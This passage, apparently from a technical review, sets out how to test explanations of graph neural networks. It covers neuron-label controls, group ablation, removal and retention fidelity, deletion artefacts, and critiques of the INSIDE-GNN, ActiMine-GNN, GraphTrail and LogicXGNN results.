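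GnnXemplar compares whole vectors, so it doesn't show what individual neurons do, and Armgaan and colleagues leave the analysis of internal activations to future work. But adapting it looks straightforward. The nodes where a neuron or an activation rule fires would replace the class, and the exemplars would be chosen from those nodes. The language model writes a program that returns yes or no for each node, so the program's output is a concept mask. The usual overlap score could then measure how well the text describes the neuron, without any subgraph matching. To avoid circular descriptions, the summaries should use only the features and connections that the network receives, not its predictions.

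## Testing whether the explanation is true

A neuron-level explanation involves three claims: the label fits the neuron, the neuron affects the prediction, and the subgraph or rule shown to the reader reflects how the model classifies graphs. Each claim needs its own test because any one can be false even if the other two are true.

### Whether the label fits the neuron

A concept search picks the highest of thousands of scores, so the winning concept should be scored again on graphs the search did not use, as Oikarinen and colleagues recommend for every neuron explanation. When the data is split, all the nodes of a graph should go in the same set, because the atoms of one molecule share neighbourhoods. If the search also chose the activation threshold, the second scoring should use the same threshold.

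The new score still needs a baseline. Suppose a neuron fires on 30 of a graph's 40 nodes, and an unrelated concept is also true of 30. They would share 22.5 nodes on average by chance, which gives an overlap score (IoU) of about 0.6. If each covered only 10 nodes, the same calculation would give 0.14. A score of 0.6 can therefore be well above chance for a rare concept but no better than chance for a common one.

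A shuffled-label control measures how high the score can get by chance. It randomly reassigns the neuron's activations among the nodes of each graph, repeats the whole search, and records the best score. After about a hundred repeats, the real label's score should be higher than nearly all the recorded ones. This control is a little too easy to pass, because neighbouring atoms often have similar activations and shuffling destroys that similarity. Shuffling only among atoms of the same element is stricter, and a label that still passes shows that the neuron responds to more than the element.

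The untrained-network control suggested earlier repeats the search on copies of the network with random weights. If a label fits neurons in these copies just as well, it may still be accurate, but it doesn't describe something the model learned.

The choice of score matters too. Only five of the 18 measures that Oikarinen and colleagues compared passed both tests described earlier, one with missing labels and the other with extra wrong labels. The table shows how often the score fell, as it should, for those five and for three that failed. Precision here means the share of the concept's inputs on which the neuron fires.

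| Measure | Fell when labels were missing | Fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 96% | 99% |
| F1 score | 94% | 100% |
| IoU | 94% | 100% |
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | 46% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |

Most failures come from rare concepts. If a neuron fires on 10 atoms out of 1,000, adding 10 wrong atoms to the correct concept lowers accuracy only from 1 to 0.99, but lowers IoU from 1 to 0.5. In simulations with concepts that covered more than 10% of inputs, every measure except recall detected the extra labels. This is reassuring for graph neurons that fire on many nodes, although the experiments used image and language models.

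Even a good measure can fail if the inputs are poorly chosen. When half of the inputs were those that activated the neuron most, correlation detected the extra labels for only 60% of neurons. Checking a label against the few molecules that activate a neuron most has the same weakness, since it misses molecules where the concept is present but the neuron doesn't activate.

### Whether the neuron matters

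Switching a neuron off and running the model again tests whether the model relies on that neuron. Redundant neurons can hide the effect, so the test should also switch off groups of neurons together. Suppose neurons *a* and *b* both have an activation of 1 on nitro groups, and a neuron in the next layer combines them, with clip limiting the result to between 0 and 1 as before.

| The next neuron computes | Both on | *a* off | *b* off | Both off |
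|---|---|---|---|---|
| clip(*a* + *b*) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| clip(*a* + *b* − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, switching off one neuron at a time suggests neither matters. In the second, each neuron seems responsible for the whole effect, so adding the single effects would count it twice. Only the group test gives the right total in both cases.

Neurons with the same label, or with strongly correlated activations, are natural groups to switch off together. Switching off any large group will disturb a small network, so the effect should be compared with that of switching off random groups of the same size and similar total activation. Comparing the effect on graphs with and without the concept tests both the label and the neurons' influence. If the neurons detect nitro groups and the model uses that signal, switching them off should lower the "mutagenic" score mainly in molecules that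 contain a nitro group.

Setting the activations to zero works well for neurons that are often silent. If a neuron is active on nearly every node, zeroing it gives the later layers inputs that never occurred in training. Replacing the activation with its average removes the differences between nodes and disturbs the rest of the network less. Running both versions takes little compute, and a conclusion that depends on which one is used deserves little confidence.

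The published comparisons for INSIDE-GNN and ActiMine-GNN delete parts of the graph without changing the neurons, so they test the explanation shown to the reader, not the neurons themselves.

### Measures for the finished explanation

Let *f*(*G*) be the class the model predicts for graph *G*, *m* the subgraph that explains the prediction, and *G* ∖ *m* what is left after deleting it. Over *N* graphs,

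$$\text{removal fidelity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{G}\mathbb{1}\big[f(G\setminus m)\neq f(G)\big],\qquad \text{retention fidelity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{G}\mathbb{1}\big[f(m)=f(G)\big]$$

where 𝟙 is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Removal fidelity tests whether the prediction needs the subgraph, and retention fidelity tests whether the subgraph is enough. Mask size is the average of |*m*|/|*G*|, the fraction of the graph that the explanation marks. For a rule that predicts the class *r*(*G*), rule fidelity is the share of graphs where *r*(*G*) = *f*(*G*).

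The toy model from the first section gives the nitro fragment (a carbon, a nitrogen and two oxygens) a "mutagenic" score of 2. Suppose the model predicts "mutagenic" whenever the score is above zero.

| Explanation | Mask size | Score after deleting it | Score when keeping only it | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whole fragment | 100% | 0 | 2 | both |
| nitro group | 75% | −1 | 3.5 | both |
| nitrogen | 25% | 0 | 0.5 | both |
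| one oxygen | 25% | 0.5 | 0.5 | retention only |

The whole fragment passes both tests without explaining anything, so the figures mean little without the mask size. A single oxygen is enough for the prediction but isn't needed. Deleting it lowers the score from 2 to 0.5, but the yes/no version doesn't register this change. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* also defines a version that measures the change in predicted probability, which it describes as more sensitive.

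The names of these measures vary so much that numbers from different papers are easy to misread.

| Measure | Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues | Raj and Mileo |
|---|---|---|
| Removal fidelity | fidelity | not reported separately |
| Retention fidelity | 1 minus infidelity | fidelity |
| Mask size | 1 minus sparsity | sparsity |

The survey's "Fidelity+" is removal fidelity, and its "Fidelity−" measures how much the prediction changes when only the subgraph remains, so a low value is good. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses Fidelity+ inconsistently, first for the effect of removing important parts and then for how well the important subgraph preserves the prediction. It also describes a characterization score that combines the two tests as a weighted harmonic mean. With equal weights, a removal fidelity of 0.9 and a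 retention fidelity of 0.1 give 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5.

### Deletion creates unfamiliar graphs

The nitrogen passes both tests in the toy example, but deleting it leaves a carbon and two oxygens with no bonds between them. No molecule in the training data looks like that. As *GInX-Eval* (2023) points out, a model may change its prediction on such a graph because the graph is unfamiliar, even if the deleted part was unimportant. Retention has the same problem, since a nitro group by itself has two bonds and a whole molecule has many more.

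Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, measured how much this matters. They took datasets with a known explanation, damaged that explanation by removing some of its edges and adding irrelevant ones, and checked whether the fidelity measures got worse as the damage increased. The table gives the rank correlation between removal fidelity and the amount of damage, where −1 is ideal. "Partial" refers to their remedy, which deletes only about 10% of the explanation's edges at a time and averages over 50 random choices.

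| Dataset | GCN, full deletion | GCN, partial | GIN, full deletion | GIN, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BA-2Motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | −0.84 | −1.00 |
| MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Full deletion worked fairly well on BA-2Motifs, but on the molecules its performance depended entirely on the model. Retention was as erratic. Partial retention, which keeps the explanation and about 90% of the other edges, again did much better. Every fidelity measure failed for the GIN on Tree-Grid, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to the network generalising poorly on that task.

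Partial deletion needs many samples to test small explanations. If each bond has a 10% chance of deletion, 81% of the samples leave both nitrogen–oxygen bonds of a nitro group in place. The method also doesn't penalise large explanations, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, so the whole graph still gets the best possible score.

According to Zheng and colleagues, GInX-Eval removes parts of the graph and then fine-tunes the model, so that the reduced graphs no longer differ from what it was trained on. But fine-tuning changes the model, so if it is still accurate after the removal, this shows that the remaining graph contains enough information for the task, not what the original model used.

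Two simpler checks leave the model unchanged. The first deletes random connected subgraphs of the same size as the explanation. If this changes the prediction as often as deleting the explanation does, the removal score mostly reflects general damage to the graph. The second replaces the explanation instead of deleting it, for example by swapping a nitro group for another group found in the dataset, so that the result is still a plausible molecule.

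Some evidence supports the standard tests. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* combines necessity and sufficiency in one score and reports that, on three datasets, this score correlates strongly with how well an explanation matches the known one. That experiment compared the overall performance of a few explanation methods, whereas Zheng and colleagues compared many damaged versions of one explanation. The standard tests may be good enough to rank very different methods but too noisy for finer distinctions.

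### Planted motifs are an imperfect answer key

Both of those studies treat a planted motif as the correct explanation. The motif does explain the label, but the model may have learned to predict the label from something else. A house is a five-node cycle with one extra edge, which gives two of its corners an extra neighbour. A model could separate the classes of BA-2Motifs by those corners alone. An explanation that highlighted only those corners would then describe the model correctly but score lower for missing the rest of the house.

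*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) reports a test where the official answer was a house-shaped motif. The house led to the correct prediction in nearly all cases, but so did a square or a triangle taken from it. The paper proposes searching for the smallest motif that works for the particular model and using that as the answer key, which takes extra computation.

A model can also accept wrong motifs. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) examined a GNN that classified planted motifs with 99.6% accuracy. *GNNInterpreter* inferred a looser rule for the class "House-X" from the explanations, then built eight other motifs that satisfied the rule. The GNN was very likely to put all eight in that class too. Comparing the explanation with the planted motif would have marked the explanation as wrong, even though it revealed this flaw in the GNN.

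Planted motifs are still useful as a first check. If a model is accurate on BA-2Motifs graphs and stays accurate when their random background changes, an explanation that marks only the background is probably wrong.

### INSIDE-GNN against the baselines

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues turned each activation rule into a mask over the graph by marking either the nodes where the rule fires and their edges, or the five or ten edges closest to those nodes. They also tried the nodes' full neighbourhoods and a mask that fades with distance. They report average gains over the best baseline of 207% in removal fidelity and 231% in the probability version. These figures may be ratios rather than gains, because in their table INSIDE-GNN's best removal fidelity on each dataset averages 2.3 times the best baseline's, a gain of about 130%.

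| Dataset | Firing nodes: removal | Mask size | Five edges: removal | Mask size | Best baseline: removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD | 57% | 23% | 42% | 0.3% | 34% |
| PROTEINS | 63% | 57% | 9% | 0.7% | 21% |
| BA-2Motifs | 49% | 99.8% | 92% | 9.5% | 52% |
| AIDS | 8% | 10% | 6% | 4.5% | 3% |
| BBBP | 34% | 13% | 26% | 3% | 20% |
| Mutagenicity | 83% | 27% | 63% | 1% | 40% |

The five-edge results are impressive on most datasets. But INSIDE-GNN tries the masks from all available rules and keeps the one with the highest removal fidelity, whereas a baseline such as GNNExplainer gets one mask per graph. If each mask had a 5% chance of changing a prediction, at least one of 60 independent masks would change it about 95% of the time. The advantage from extra attempts is smaller in practice, because INSIDE-GNN's masks overlap and not every rule fires in every graph, but a fair comparison would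 still give the baselines the same number of attempts. It would also help to choose the mask by one measure and report its score on another.

On BA-2Motifs, three of the five kinds of mask cover about 99% of the graph. Deleting what they cover leaves the model with almost the same input every time, so the prediction changed for every house and no cycle, or 49% of graphs overall. These masks also have perfect retention fidelity, because keeping 99% of a graph hardly changes it.

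The five-edge masks on BA-2Motifs show the problem of unfamiliar graphs most clearly. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues note that deleting edges cannot turn a cycle into a house. Yet in 84% of the graphs with a cycle, deleting five edges made the model predict a house. These changes count as successes, although the new predictions must be wrong. They may show that the model needs the cycle to predict the cycle class, but they are equally consistent with a model that predicts "house" for any unfamiliar graph.

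GNNExplainer usually did better on retention. Its ordinary masks weight edges instead of deleting them and cover about half of the graph on most datasets, so the table also compares masks of five edges.

| Dataset | INSIDE-GNN, firing nodes | GNNExplainer, ordinary mask | INSIDE-GNN, five edges | GNNExplainer, five edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD | 95% | 92% | 66% | 50% |
| PROTEINS | 80% | 96% | 65% | 40% |
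| BA-2Motifs | 100% | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| AIDS | 19% | 99% | 19% | 94% |
| BBBP | 54% | 90% | 43% | 82% |
| Mutagenicity | 71% | 86% | 54% | 65% |

When explanations have five edges each, GNNExplainer performs best on the three molecular datasets and INSIDE-GNN on the two protein datasets. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues suggest combining several rules in one mask.

On AIDS, all five kinds of INSIDE-GNN mask have the same retention fidelity, 19%, as do PGM-Explainer and a gradient-based method. About a fifth of the molecules belong to the smaller class, so the model probably puts almost every fragment in that class, whatever the fragment contains. If so, the figure reflects the model's default answer for small graphs and doesn't measure how good an explanation is.

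### ActiMine-GNN's two figures are one

Raj and Mileo measured retention fidelity for masks from ActiMine-GNN's second-layer rules.

| Dataset | Retention fidelity | "Infidelity" | Mask size |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 0.94 | 0.06 | 18% |
| AIDS | 0.91 | 0.09 | 15% |
| BBBP | 0.88 | 0.12 | 17% |

Retention this high with masks this small would be a strong result. But the paper is wrong to treat low infidelity as evidence that removing the subgraph sharply reduces the model's confidence. It defines infidelity as one minus fidelity, so the calculation never uses the graph with the subgraph removed. The single oxygen in the toy example would have a fidelity of 1 and an infidelity of 0, even though deleting it doesn't change the prediction.

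In the one removal they describe, deleting a node from a five-node cycle breaks the cycle and changes the prediction to "house". They say this happens in 94% of the graphs where the rule applies. That would be removal fidelity, but they give it as the source of the 0.94 that the table presents as retention. The paper needs separate numbers for removal fidelity and retention. As with INSIDE-GNN, they chose the kind of mask that gave each graph the highest fidelity, and they left out graphs where no rule fired.

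A more serious problem with the baseline comparison is that Raj and Mileo may have misread the baselines' "sparsity" values. They list PGM-Explainer's as 0.85 on AIDS and take it to mean that the method keeps 85% of the graph. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues list 0.855 for the same method and dataset, but they use the word for the share left out, so the mask is about 15% of the graph, the same size as ActiMine-GNN's. Nearly all the other baseline values also match between the two papers. If Raj and Mileo took them from Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues' table, their conclusion that ActiMine-GNN gives the smallest masks doesn't follow.

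The fidelity values also differ between the two papers. GNNExplainer's retention on AIDS is 0.49 in one and 0.99 in the other, although both papers explain three-layer GCNs with 20 neurons per layer and identical accuracies. Even GNNExplainer's five-edge masks reached 0.94 in the earlier paper. Rerunning all the methods on the same model, with the same code for the measures, would settle the question.

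### GraphTrail and the rule that the reader sees

Unlike a mask, a rule can be accurate inside a program but inaccurate in the form a person reads. This happens in GraphTrail (Armgaan et al., 2024), which explains a model in four steps.

1. Collect all the distinct computation trees in the training graphs.
2. Estimate each tree's Shapley value, which is the average change in the model's performance when the pooling step includes nodes with that tree, taken over many sets of other trees.
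3. Keep the trees with the highest values, and use an evolutionary search to find a short formula over them, with AND, OR, NOT and XOR, that predicts the model's output.
4. Draw each tree as the subgraph that most often produces it.

Armgaan and colleagues measured rule fidelity after the third step and got 72% on Mutagenicity, against 62% for GLGExplainer, the earlier rule-based method. But the reader sees the result of the fourth step, which replaces each tree with just one of the subgraphs that can produce it, a difficulty the team acknowledges. A hexagon and a triangle of carbons have the same computation trees, so replacing the hexagon with a triangle in the drawing would not change the measured fidelity.

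The GraphTrail paper also tested GLGExplainer in its readable form, with each concept replaced by a representative subgraph. GLGExplainer's fidelity fell from 62% to 53% on Mutagenicity and from 48% to zero on the artificial BAMultiShapes dataset. The paper did not test GraphTrail's own drawings this way.

*LogicXGNN* applies that test, which it calls data-grounded fidelity, to both methods. A program checks which of the explanation's subgraphs occur in each test graph and evaluates the rule for every class. The explanation counts as correct for a graph only if the only true rule is the one for the class the model predicts. Weights keep the larger class from dominating the score. The table compares this score with the fidelity of the same rules before translation into subgraphs.

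| Dataset | LogicXGNN, grounded | GraphTrail, before | GraphTrail, grounded | GLGExplainer, before | GLGExplainer, grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 83% | 85% | 80% | 58% | 31% |
| BBBP | 85% | 97% | 50% | 53% | no rules found |
| Mutagenicity | 81% | 74% | 66% | 62% | 39% |
| NCI1 | 74% | 69% | 60% | 58% | 10% |
| IMDB-Binary | 74% | 67% | 35% | 54% | 0% |

LogicXGNN beats GraphTrail by 21 points on average, though by only 3 on BAMultiShapes. Scores can fall below 50% because contradictory or missing answers count as errors.

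The introduction to *LogicXGNN* uses Mutagenicity as its example, stating that GraphTrail's fidelity there is 66% before grounding and that none of its subgraphs is chemically valid. The paper's own tables contradict this, giving a fidelity of 74% before grounding and 66% after, with 62% of the subgraphs valid. BBBP is the example that fits the argument. GraphTrail's formula agrees with the model on 97% of molecules there, but none of its subgraphs occurs in a real molecule. The readable rule therefore gives every molecule the same answer, which scores exactly 50%. The programming error mentioned earlier is partly responsible, so a corrected version might do better.

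The people who proposed this measure also built the method that scores best on it, and some details of the test favour that method. A LogicXGNN pattern can match a graph through learned conditions on node features, such as "at least two oxygens", while the other methods need the graph to contain an exact copy of the subgraph. The published LogicXGNN results also use whichever decision tree depth did best. A stricter comparison would choose the depth on separate data and allow LogicXGNN only the subgraphs it displays. The measure is still sensible, because it tests the explanation that people receive.

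High rule fidelity can also be trivial. On BAMultiShapes, LogicXGNN's rules matched every prediction of a GAT that was only 47.5% accurate. Armgaan and colleagues also report perfect fidelity for a GAT on this dataset. Most likely, the network gives every graph the same class, which any rule can reproduce.

Agreement on real graphs also can't show which of two features is the cause when they tend to occur together, such as a nitro group and the benzene ring it is usually attached to. Telling them apart requires altered molecules that contain one without the other.

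### An order for the tests

It makes sense to start with the tests that can rule out an explanation cheaply.

1. Before looking for explanations, set aside two groups of graphs, one for choosing settings and one for the final test. Record the model's accuracy on the final group and how often it predicts each class.
2. Score each neuron's label on graphs that the search didn't use, with both IoU and correlation. Look at some graphs where the neuron is silent as well as those where it fires.
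3. Repeat the search with shuffled activations and with untrained networks. Drop labels that don't beat the shuffled scores, and don't describe a label as learned if untrained networks match it equally well.
4. Switch off groups of neurons with the same label, and compare the effect with that of random groups, separately for graphs with and without the concept.
5. Choose the kind of mask and its size on the first group of graphs. If a method tries several masks per graph, give its rivals as many attempts.
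6. Measure removal and retention on the final group, separately for each class and at several mask sizes. Include random connected subgraphs of the same sizes.
7. Repeat the deletions a few edges at a time, and try substitutions that leave a realistic graph.
8. Evaluate each rule in the form that the reader will see, and compare it with always predicting the most common class.
9. Retrain the model with different random seeds and run everything again, keeping the results for each seed separate.
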